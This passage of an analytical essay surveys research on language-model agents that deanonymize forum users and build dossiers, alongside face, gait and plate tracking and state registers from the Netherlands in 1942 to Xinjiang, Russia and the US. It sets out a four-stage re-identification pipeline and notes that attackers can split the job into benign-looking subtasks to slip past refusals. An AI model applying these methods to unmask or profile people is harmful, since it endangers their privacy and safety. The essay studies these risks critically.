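In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their main test on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own pages on LinkedIn, where people use their real names. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed the link, names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to name the author from the summary.

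The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost one to four dollars, and the agent took minutes to do a search that could take a human investigator hours. On two smaller sets of users from the discussion site Reddit, it identified 25% to 52% of people, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right.

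Researchers can't tell from an open web search how much of the work the search engine did, so Lermen and colleagues also built a system with four separate stages. In the extract stage, a language model reads an account's posts and writes a short profile of the author, including details such as work, city and interests. In the search stage, another model turns each profile into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software can then quickly find the 100 nearest candidates among tens of thousands. In the reason stage, a cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a more capable model checks any match in detail. In the calibrate stage, the system scores its confidence in each match and drops those below a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false links but more missed ones, a trade-off the operator also faces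 in Fellegi and Sunter's method.

They tested this on 987 LinkedIn users whose accounts were among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were right, they measured recall, the share of the 987 matched correctly. An adapted version of the old Netflix method, which compared 332 fixed attributes such as cities and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1%, or one person. Embedding search alone reached 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised it to 45.1%, or about 445 people.

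The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the Netflix method was designed for film ratings, not careers. When both methods used the same film reviews, which a model had extracted from Reddit comments, the AI system matched only 2.8% of people at 99% precision and the Netflix method matched none. The AI system did much better with more information. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of the data and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

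The only people in the study who had been promised anonymity were scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI. Anthropic published 125 of these interviews after partly redacting them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had described past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, checking by hand because they had no answer key.

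### Easy targets and larger pools

Lermen and colleagues say their Hacker News users were probably easier to find than most people, since someone who links to their own CV may not care much about anonymity. They expect recall to be lower elsewhere, but argue that the rate of wrong names should stay the same, because a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about harder targets.

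The candidate pool was also much smaller than a country's population. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Extending that trend gives about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. The second estimate is for a pool about a thousand times larger than the largest one tested, so it is little more than a guess. Still, accuracy declined much more slowly than that of older writing-style software.

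Matching is harder when many accounts have no counterpart in the pool. Everyone had a true match in the main tests, but a police force searching a whole forum could not count on that. Lermen and colleagues tested this with Reddit users whose comment histories they had split in two, plus 5,000 users with no second half to find. They estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

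That estimate is probably too optimistic. To keep 90% precision when matches are so rare, the system could wrongly name no more than about one unmatched account in a million, and a test on 5,000 accounts can't establish a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the test would still have produced no errors more than a third of the time, but fewer than one in 20 of the names the system gave would be right. The method is already good enough for finding leads and for working through a list of people who are likely to be in the pool, but its accuracy in mass searches is unproven.

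### Later tests and defences

Other groups have confirmed the basic result. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents very few ratings from the Netflix data. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, against 56.0% for a classical method. In other tests, agents linked people to their names during harmless tasks without being told to. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used language models to find anonymous reviews by the same author among tens of thousands of texts, with accuracy well above chance.

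*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, most of whom had ordinary occupations. It found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. This rate is much lower than nine in 33, but neither result was checked against the interviewees' real identities, and the *AgentDoxx* attack used a fairly small model.

To know the correct identity in each case, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. The best systems identified 47% to 48% of these people. When the right name appeared in the search results, the systems picked it out 91% of the time. But even the best system's searches found the right name in only 53% of cases, so most failures occurred because the search missed the person. Wen and Li warn that their figures do not estimate the risk for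 a whole population, because everyone in the set had a public presence online.

Some models can now identify a writer without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviewers' identities had never been public, so the model must have relied on their other writing. It gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for a model released less than two months earlier.

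Success depended heavily on how much a person had already published. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same Reddit community over the past year, and 2% of comments by people with none. It named every short-story writer whose books had over 10,000 ratings on the review site Goodreads, but only 4% of those with no profile there. An official with a Reddit username would still have to find the legal name of the person using the account.

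Removing names from a text gives little protection. Wen and Li masked the named people, places and organisations in 143 of their interviews, and in 85% of them at least one of 12 AI systems still identified the speaker. Replacing revealing details with false ones cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%. Some systems treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

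Careful rewriting works better. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a method in which an AI agent finds the details that could give a speaker away, then replaces them with vaguer ones. Attackers identified at most seven of 53 speakers, against 26 to 40 when only names were masked, and the transcripts kept about three-quarters of the information a researcher would want. But this protects only text that is rewritten before it is published. Marta posted hers years ago, and a government that can order the forum to hand over the originals would read those instead.

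AI companies could make their models refuse such requests. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about his study, Lermen doubts that this would help much, because an attacker can split the job into summarising, searching and ranking tasks that each look like normal use. Anyone can also download an open model for free and run it without a company monitoring its use. Two of the five strongest configurations that Wen and Li tested used open models.

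### Faces, gait, clothes and cars

Face search over web photographs makes links through Marta's face, as these systems do through her writing. Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of images from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. A police officer uploads a photograph, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The officer usually finds the name in a caption or profile on those pages. PimEyes sells a similar search of the open web to anyone, though it says it leaves out social networks.

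Clearview's algorithm has done well in NIST's tests, but those use mugshots and official photographs, and no public test measures its accuracy on the company's own collection. The collection's size is a strength, but it also increases the number of false matches. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a billion comparisons, a search of 50 billion images would return about 50 pictures of other people. Officers therefore have to check the results against other evidence, but they do not always do so. In 2022 a man in Georgia spent nearly a week in jail over thefts in Louisiana after a Clearview search led police to him.

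Clearview's legal position differs by country. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the EU and disputes the regulators' authority, so the fines are hard to collect. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also prohibited building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage. In the United States, a 2022 settlement under an Illinois privacy law stops Clearview from selling most private businesses access to its database, but police forces outside Illinois can still buy access.

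Private citizens can use the same technique against the state. *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026) describes ICE List, a website that uses face recognition, public databases and social media to name masked US immigration agents. By January 2026, seven months after it began, the site had about 2,000 names. A Department of Homeland Security employee then leaked the details of roughly 4,500 staff, more than twice as many as the site had collected.

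Gait recognition can also track people on camera when their faces aren't visible. It compares the way people walk, usually from their outline, and works from further away than face recognition. In laboratory footage of 124 people, the best methods identify the right person more than 95% of the time when nobody changes coat or carries a bag. On footage of 4,000 shoppers in a supermarket, leading methods from 2023 and 2024 were right roughly three-quarters of the time. A city has far more people, so gait recognition is useful for choosing among a few suspects but poor at identifying a stranger.

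Matching by clothing is more accurate over a short period. On a standard test of about 1,500 people filmed by six cameras, software finds the same person again more than 95% of the time, but accuracy falls sharply once people change their clothes. The American company Veritone sells police a tool that follows people by features such as body size, hair and clothes. Laws on biometrics may not cover it, because clothing isn't a biometric. The AI Act treats gait as a biometric, and it allows police to use biometrics to identify people remotely in real time in public places only in a few situations, such as searching for a missing person.

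Vehicles are the easiest to follow. Networks of roadside cameras in the United States read billions of number plates a month. The software also records a car's make, colour and visible damage, so police can search for a car even if nobody saw the plate. New Hampshire requires police to delete most readings within three minutes, while some states set no limit. Number plates are compulsory and linked to the owner's name in the vehicle register, so tracking cars at this scale already relies on identity infrastructure.

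None of these methods has to identify Marta immediately, because a single card payment can later link her name to movements the cameras have already recorded.

### Cheap reading

A state gains little from linking records if nobody has time to read the result. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. It answered questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. In one case it worked out a home address from an email domain that encoded the street and house number. In another it found two overlapping relationships that the volunteer thought he had hidden.

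The cost was $16 against nearly $300, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology site. Full dossiers cost about $100 and averaged 12,800 words. The 89 volunteers who rated their own dossiers gave them a mean accuracy score of 8.2 out of 10. Paleka and colleagues report that the volunteers' median estimate of the human work involved was 30 hours. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a simpler system that profiles people from their social media, costs about $0.16 per target. Covering a country of 40 million would cost $6.4 million with this system and $4 billion with full dossiers. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to profiling everyone roughly, but it still limits how many people a government can study closely.

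A state that stores phone calls gains even more. Suppose 40 million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone. Since each call has two people on it, that makes 200 million minutes of conversation a day. Listening to all of it would take about 417,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If one graphics processor can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, about 1,400 processors could transcribe each day's calls within a day. The transcripts would come to about 30 billion words a day, and processing them with a model at a dollar per million words would cost $30,000.

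People would still have to deal with the software's mistakes. If the calls average four minutes, there are 50 million a day, and software that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 50,000 false alarms daily. A government could ignore these errors if it only wanted to know which districts people were angry in, but not if it made arrests based on the software's summaries.

Criminals already use models this way. *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026) describes malware called Volta-Autodoxer, which sorts and evaluates stolen data ranging from passwords to food delivery receipts. Governments are also buying the capability. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". An earlier contract with Anthropic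 had prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

### Where the names come from

Every successful identification in these studies led to an existing record with a name on it. For the Hacker News users, this was usually a LinkedIn page or other public information about their careers, and for the scientists it was their published papers. AI can work out which named record matches an unnamed one, but only if the named record already exists.

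| What the state starts with | Where the name comes from | Who is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | LinkedIn pages, staff lists, publications | People whose work leaves no public trace, and people who post little |
| A face on camera, no register | Captioned photographs on the web | People whose photographs, and whose friends' photographs, are private |
| A face on camera, with a register | The enrolment photograph | People the state never enrolled |
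| A way of walking | No large named collection is public | Nearly everyone |
| A number plate | The vehicle register | Passengers and people without cars |

The voluntary sets cover much less of the population than a good register does. LinkedIn reports more than 1.2 billion members. Even if each account belonged to a different living person, about six people in seven would be missing, and the missing share would be higher in a country where few people work in offices. The UN's telecoms agency estimated that 2.2 billion people did not use the internet in 2025, while roughly nine people in ten have some official proof of identity. Photographs probably cover more people than career profiles, since people appear in pictures their friends post, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many people in any country Clearview could name.

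As a rough estimate, an agent that did as well on a country of 40 million people as on the Hacker News users would name about 27 million correctly and 3 million wrongly, and leave 10 million without a name. At the 3.4% rate that Wen and Li found among Anthropic's interviewees, it would name about 1.4 million. The share in most countries is probably somewhere in between, and is likely to rise as models improve and posts accumulate. But even a better model can't name someone who appears in no named source.

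A government might get around this by using private messages instead of public pages. People sign emails, greet each other by name and give couriers their addresses, so a model that could read everyone's messages might work out whose phone was whose without any registration law. Its list could cover nearly everyone with a phone, though nicknames, shared handsets and people with the same name would cause errors. I know of no published test of this on a whole country. It is still the most plausible way for AI to replace a register, but it requires access to private communications on the scale that Russia's security service has.

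Besides its size, a compulsory register differs from these sets in covering people who would rather not be in it. An organiser can stay off LinkedIn and ask her friends not to post her picture, but she can't easily do without a phone, a pension or a clinic. The register also gives each person one entry, whereas a website may hold three accounts for one person and several for people who do not exist. The person being sought is rarely missing from the register, but a LinkedIn search would miss Marta if she had never joined.

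A register alone is a poor reference set for matching text, though, because it holds Marta's name, birth date, sex and address but not her night shifts or her opinion of the mayor. Suppose a model infers from her posts that she is a woman of about 40 living in a particular district of 25,000 people. If it can place her age within a five-year band, about 780 people in the register fit. If payroll records use the same ID number, they can show which of these women are nurses. If one woman in a hundred there is a nurse, about eight remain. Phone logs for the minutes when she posted could then single her out.

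A list of possible names helps a model identify people even when it contains nothing else. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, it correctly named the reviewer for 76% of a sample of reviews, up from 55% without the list. The model had probably seen many of these people's papers in training, so a list of 40 million people whose writing it had not seen would help it much less.

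AI can therefore replace a register when the state is interested in one person, when it needs only a rough picture, or when the people it wants to watch do much in public under their own names. A government trying to identify an anonymous critic among academics or journalists may need only an AI subscription and a few dollars. When a state wants to act on nearly everyone, AI makes a register more useful, because models can check doubtful matches that once needed clerks and file information from calls and messages under the right person's identity number.

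A state without a register could also start one by storing the names a model inferred. The list would be most complete for educated people in cities and least complete for the old, the poor and people who had been careful about what they revealed. The state would have to make these groups register to include them.

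## Linked identity systems in use, from card files to AI

States used registers to control people long before they had software. In 1884, on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, the US authorities counted the Native American residents and gave each man a brass tag. The tag's shape stood for his tribe and a letter for his band, while a number that any soldier could read linked him to his entry in the officers' books. The authorities severely punished any man who did not wear his tag at all times. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of population data in human rights abuses, quotes a memoir whose writer thought the system worked perfectly.

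### The Dutch register under occupation

By 1940 the Netherlands had a new population register meant to follow each resident "from cradle to grave", as the head of its statistics office had put it in 1938. He expected it to simplify local administration and help social research. The Germans took it over after invading in May 1940, much as the Taliban took over biometric records in Afghanistan in 2021. J. L. Lentz, who by then ran the registration office, quickly adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma.

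Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, describes how the Germans used registration to identify Jews for deportation. In January 1941 the German governor, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Almost all did, and the Nazis classed about 140,000 of the 160,820 registrants as Jews. Clerks copied the forms onto cards in the population register, then sent the forms to an inspectorate in The Hague, where typists made two copies of a card catalogue of Jews. One copy went to the German office that chose whom to deport. The typing took months, so the German security police, rather than wait, ordered towns, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish residents. The deportations to the death camps began in July 1942.

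About 27% of the Jews in the Netherlands survived the Holocaust, a far smaller share than in Belgium or France. At Belgium's survival rate, about 46,000 more people would have lived.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share who survived | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Had the authorities registered Jews? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who controlled the deportations | German police, almost alone | German police, sharing power with a military government | German police, dependent on the French government |
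| Share of deported Jews whom local police arrested | One in four | One in six | Two in three |

The historian Johan Blom put most weight on the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its nearly complete register and its hard-to-forge identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson also stress the register. They note that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 14,500 German citizens did register, and Croes found that across the country they were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. Jews of other nationalities did survive more often. But Croes worked from the registration lists, so he could not count anyone who had stayed off them.

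Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, distinguishes the hypothesis that registration was an essential step in the persecution from the hypothesis that it was a useful aid. The comparison with France and Belgium favours the second, because the authorities there had also registered Jews. According to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, part of a course by a European network of Holocaust archives, French police used names and addresses from French files to arrest almost 13,000 people around Paris in July 1942.

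The historians Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, attribute the difference mainly to who ran the deportations and how. The German police in the Netherlands issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then cancelled them one by one, so many people did not hide until it was too late. In October 1942 they rounded up more than 12,000 people at once, Jewish men already in Dutch labour camps and their families at home. In Belgium, violent raids soon drove most of the remaining Jews into hiding. In France, protests by bishops helped persuade the government to stop large-scale arrests that autumn. Dutch networks for hiding people mostly developed after the strikes of spring 1943, when the Germans had already deported most of the victims.

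Croes has a different objection to blaming the register. Officials registered Jews the same way throughout the country, yet 25% survived in Amsterdam, 52% in Enschede and 19% in Winterswijk. He concludes that registration made persecution easier but did not ensure its success, and he thinks historians have neglected the hunt for people in hiding. At least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands, and he estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. Griffioen and Zeller put the share caught nearer a third, since some of the 12,000 were arrested only for breaking a curfew or another anti-Jewish rule. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties seized about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding.

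His argument shows that the register cannot explain the differences between towns, but the register may still have mattered, because something that is the same in every town can lower survival in all of them. The register was less useful once a family had left the address on its card, because the police could then learn from the card only that the family was missing. Finding them took informers, money and time. The evidence better supports the view that the register was a useful aid than that it was an essential step, though it probably helped a great deal in the first months, when most people were still at home.

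To measure these survival rates, Croes and Tammes had to link the old lists to a memorial book of the dead. They matched birth dates and the first two letters of each name, so a single misspelling could cause a victim to be counted as a survivor. Their average survival rate was 29.6% instead of 27.1%. If missed matches explain the whole gap, the software missed about 3% of the dead, close to the 4.1% of matches missed in English hospital records.

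### Xinjiang: simple rules and 200,000 officials

In Xinjiang, a region of western China, the police linked many more kinds of record through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data on everyone in the region and flags people for officials to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) analyses the phone app that officials use to access the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. Because nobody logged in to the live system, the report details what the app prompts officials to do, but not how often they do it.

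The system files everything under each person's national ID number. Officials enter a person's height, blood type, car, bank account and relatives, along with any religious practices that the state considers suspicious. Other data comes from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Some checkpoints have gates that secretly read the identifying numbers of passing phones. The system uses these sources to track the movements of each person's phone, ID card and vehicle.

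Several of the platform's alerts are designed to catch people using a car, ID card or phone number registered to someone else, which can link records to the wrong person. When an alert is triggered, the platform can send an officer to find out why. At petrol stations, for example, cameras read the number plate and the driver must swipe an ID card, which shows whether the driver is the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the platform detects a borrowed phone, but a gate that reads phones beside a checkpoint that reads ID cards would be enough.

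In most countries, a SIM in somebody else's name gives its user some protection, but in Xinjiang the police would have a reason to visit the 1,000 people in the earlier protest example whose SIMs were in the wrong name. One former resident, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, said an official frightened her mother by asking how long she had had her phone number. Her mother then bought a new SIM with her son's ID card, and two days later the authorities detained them both for buying it and using it to call Aylin, who was abroad.

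The platform also flags gaps in the data as suspicious. When a phone, car or ID card drops out of the records, an official must choose a reason from a menu. For a missing ID card, the choices include criminal detention and "political education", the state's term for its internment camps. This suggests the platform sometimes sent officials to look for people the state itself had locked up. Another choice is that the person has left Xinjiang, so the platform may have had no connection to police systems elsewhere in China.

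Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to consist of if-then rules. For example, if a driver did not own the car, officials were to investigate the driver, and if a household used too much electricity, they were to ask what it was for. Officials also had a list of 36 types of people who needed special attention, including people who seldom used their front door and people who had stopped using a smartphone. The system did use machine learning to recognise faces on camera and to check a face against the photograph on an ID card. Human Rights Watch could not tell to what extent the central servers used more sophisticated analysis, but the rules in the app did not require it.

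Rules like these flag enormous numbers of harmless people, and the government used staff to deal with that. From 2014 it sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch people at home, one for every 65 of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From 2016 a second campaign required officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes, and there is no sign that families could refuse. During visits, officials asked questions and typed the answers into apps such as the IJOP's.

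If the rules flagged one person in 200 each day, there would be 65,000 investigations a day. At half a day each, they would occupy 32,500 people full time. Few police forces could spare that many. Xinjiang could, but one official still lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The app let superiors score how well officials completed their tasks, and during the campaign the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal.

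By credible estimates, the authorities held up to a million people in the camps. When the platform matched a person at a checkpoint, the code allowed three responses: collecting information, holding the person for interrogation, or arresting them immediately. Alim, a former detainee, said he moved freely for a week after his release, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that it would be better for him to stay at home.

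The code doesn't show how many camp inmates the platform selected. Officials also detained people after searching their phones by hand, and were told to take everyone who "ought to be taken". Human Rights Watch concluded that catching real terrorists was not a central goal. A system that often picked harmless people would still serve a government trying to subdue a whole population.

### Myanmar's checkpoints

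Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021 and built its linked identity system in about three years. According to Biometric Update's *Myanmar elections draw attention to its digital surveillance record*, in 2022 the military made all mobile users register their SIMs again with a national registration number, full name, home address and photograph. In 2023 it began collecting biometric data for electronic ID cards. In 2024 it deployed the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS), reportedly with Chinese help.

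PSMS lets the authorities check a traveller's registration number against criminal records at checkpoints, hotels and ticket counters. The Dutch police of 1942 could have done the same lookup with a card index and a telephone, but not at every hotel desk. Nobody has to judge who looks suspicious, because the police have already put the name on the list. A traveller could defeat the check with a borrowed card, but the system also includes face recognition, which could presumably detect this by comparing the card's photograph with the person holding it.

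Biometric Update gives no arrest figures, so its account is evidence of what the system can do, but not of how many people it has caught. The system could also restrict people without catching them, because someone wanted by the police over a 2021 protest may avoid long-distance buses and hotels. But the checks work only where the military controls the roads and counters, and fighting continues across the country.

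The military also still uses older methods. The authorities stop people in the street and order them to unlock their phones. The UN counted at least 170 people killed by military air strikes during the election period from late December 2025 to late January 2026. People who escape to India must give their biometrics to an Indian government portal, and many fear that the data will reach the regime they left.

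### Russia: the metro and the draft

Moscow introduced its Sfera face recognition system to the public as a convenient way to pay for the metro. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that by 2022 the authorities had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after identifying them through Sfera. Many past protesters also said that the police arrested them ahead of large public holidays, before any protest had begun. Sfera draws on records from public services, local administration and passport databases. A 2022 law restricts how organisations may store and share biometric data, but it exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement.

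Unlike PSMS, Sfera has to recognise people who have not shown a card. A short list of wanted people makes that much easier. Suppose the cameras see six million faces a day and the police are looking for 1,000 people. At a false match rate of one in a million, the system would raise about 6,000 false alarms a day, far too many for officers to pursue. At one in a billion, it would raise about six. The stricter setting would miss more of the people on the list, but regular commuters pass the cameras twice a day, so the software has many chances to recognise them. Searching for all 13 million residents at once would lose the advantage of a short list.

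The list has to come from somewhere else. The police already knew the names of people they had arrested at earlier protests, and the passport database held their photographs. The 141 detentions are few for a city of that size, and nobody outside the police knows how many cases went unreported. But they show how easily a payment system can become a police tool. The same happened to health codes in China and to traffic cameras in Iran, which police used to enforce the hijab.

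Russia's electronic draft register does not need biometric recognition. A 2023 law required the government to combine state records into a single list of people liable for military service and allowed it to serve call-up papers online. A summons counts as delivered seven days after it appears in the register, even if the man has never opened it. He then cannot legally leave the country. If he fails to report within 20 days, he also loses the right to drive, register a car or home, or take out a loan. Russia tried the system in three regions before extending it.

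Draft officers used to have to deliver a paper notice in person, so many men avoided service by living somewhere other than their registered address. Under the new law, border guards, banks and licensing offices can all refuse a man because they use records about the same identified person. It is less clear how reliably they apply these restrictions.

### The United States since 2025

The United States has no compulsory population register, so its government has to build the equivalent from other files. *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* (Diehm and Royer, 2026), a fiercely critical study of digital identity, describes a searchable national citizenship database that the government unveiled in June 2025. Officials use it for voter roll checks, benefit eligibility decisions and deportation cases. It joins immigration records to Social Security records, so the Social Security number largely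 serves as a national ID number.

A database like this can find the right person and still be wrong about them. If its citizenship entry were out of date for one registered voter in a thousand, perhaps because they became citizens after getting their Social Security numbers, checking 50 million voters would flag 50,000 citizens as foreigners. Whether they could still vote would depend on how much time and help officials gave them to prove the record wrong.

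Immigration agents can also start a search from a person's face. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* summarises the findings of three campaign groups, Mijente, Just Futures Law and Surveillance Resistance Lab, on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents, and CBP's systems compare these with hundreds of millions of biometric records. The groups count more than 100,000 uses of the app in Minnesota, Chicago and elsewhere. The government keeps the data for 15 years.

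According to the groups, ICE officials have treated a match as definitive proof of someone's citizenship status and allowed agents to disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. This practice matters more than the software's exact accuracy. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate of the leading algorithms in NIST's 2024 tests, 100,000 searches for people who were not in the database would produce about 100 wrong matches. The real rate is probably higher, because agents take photographs in the street and CBP's collection is many times larger than NIST's. Agents could resolve most of these errors on the street by accepting a birth certificate, but if they disregard it, a citizen may have to prove her identity from detention.

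The groups oppose these agencies' policies, and the most serious claims have not been settled in court. Plaintiffs in a Maine lawsuit allege that the government used Mobile Fortify and other tools to intimidate people who filmed arrests. Legal observers in Minnesota and Illinois reported that agents photographed them and their vehicles. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, had released no policy on the app despite requests from Congress, so outsiders can't easily check how agents handle a disputed match.

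ICE also has a contract worth up to $9.2 million with Clearview AI, which says it holds more than 70 billion photographs. Clearview can find people who never gave the state a photograph, so this is the closest any of these governments has come to tracking people without a register, although the agencies use it alongside official files. An ICE analysis system called RAVEn combines camera footage, social media, number-plate readings and commercial location data, and it can compare faces with driving licence photographs. Most American adults have to give the state a photograph to drive, so the United States has obtained much of the coverage of a national register from documents that people need for other reasons.

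### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues compared Sfera and the Xinjiang platform with four systems in countries that democracy indexes class as democracies: Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, British police vans with live face recognition, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam called SlimmeCheck, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend people as targets in Gaza. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current use. They expected the features that enable repression to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found similar features in both, in different combinations.

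One was that governments centralise administrative data and use it for policing or political punishment. The others were gaps in the law, users who ignore the required checks, and software that encodes traits such as ethnicity or nationality. Government records have a much larger role in the comparison than in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, an earlier paper that Barez co-wrote.

Sania and colleagues also found that the harm does not depend on highly capable models. In Xinjiang, for example, advanced cameras fed data into a set of simple rules that decided whom to detain. Lavender had an error margin of about 10% and was more likely to flag people who often changed their phone or address, as people do in a war. The Israeli military says its analysts check each target against international law, but according to investigative reports they sometimes spent only 20 seconds confirming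 that the target was male. In these cases, the software's mistakes harmed the people it selected, and the officials who used it had little reason to correct them.

Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits. Tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch. It is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled, and its design and testing are the best documented. Lavender has reportedly gone out of use, but nobody has confirmed it.

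Flock's cameras complicate the finding about centralisation. Businesses, neighbourhood associations and police forces in more than 6,000 cities each own their data, so no single official could order the network to close. Informal sharing has let federal agents get around state laws on number-plate data. A government can therefore do without a central database if it can search many separate ones, though it still needs the number plates and the vehicle register.

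The study can't show that administrative data causes repression. It examined only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had enough public documentation in English, and it did not examine features that might prevent harm, leaving those for later work. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, adds that six systems are too few to generalise from. He also notes that the researchers found more technical detail on Xinjiang's platform than on Flock's cameras, which makes the two harder to compare.

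The five national cases have a similar weakness as evidence for the necessity claim. Every government started from an identifier or document that the state had issued to a large part of its population, and none followed everyone by inference alone, which is what the claim predicts. But most of these governments already had such records, and a state with a register has no reason to try inference alone, which is harder. The Xinjiang and Sfera systems also predate the language models that can link forum posts to a name, so they could not have shown whether inference alone would work.

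The deadliest persecution of these cases used typists and card indexes, and the authorities in Xinjiang locked up as many as a million people with the help of rules a clerk could have applied by hand. In both places, reliable links between records and people mattered more than clever analysis, and the state had enough staff to act on the results. Better models would mainly save labour. If a model could settle nine alerts in ten from the records alone, for example by noticing that the driver is the car owner's brother, the 65,000 daily investigations in the Xinjiang example would fall to 6,500. A much smaller force could then watch the same population, although someone would still have to follow up the remaining alerts in person.

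## Whether tracking keeps a regime in power

A government can lose power to its citizens even if it can find any of them. To survive, it has to stop enough people from acting together against it, and tracking helps with some parts of this far more than others.

If a mayor's officials know that Marta is organising against him, they can use an identity register, SIM registration and a year of phone logs to find out where she lives, where she slept last Tuesday and whom she calls most. If nobody has done anything yet, the same records can help them predict which of the city's million residents will organise against him next year only if those people already behave differently from their neighbours and somebody can work out how.

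### Finding people and predicting them

For about twenty years, China's police have used linked records to find people they had already identified. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) describes the Golden Shield Project, which connected local population databases to a watch list and to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. If a listed petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system found her ID number on the list and alerted her local police, who sent officers to stop her.

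Predicting who will become a threat is much harder than confirming a suspect's identity. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that prediction presents a government with "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people by risk needs a threshold above which the police take notice. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also many harmless people, whose grievances build up, while a high one bothers fewer people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm who someone is when the police already have a suspect, so their argument is mainly about prediction.

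Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else, it will flag nearly all ten threats, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat. The authorities must then either ignore the alerts, which makes the system pointless, or pursue them and antagonise thousands of people. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that more computing power cannot change this arithmetic, because opponents will always be rare.

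### Whether better AI would help

That conclusion is too strong, because the police can check the flagged people again. If a second check is also 99% accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will clear all but about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people, and a third such check would leave about one.

| Independent checks, each 99% accurate | Innocent people still flagged | Real threats still flagged, on average | Share of flagged people who are threats |
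|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
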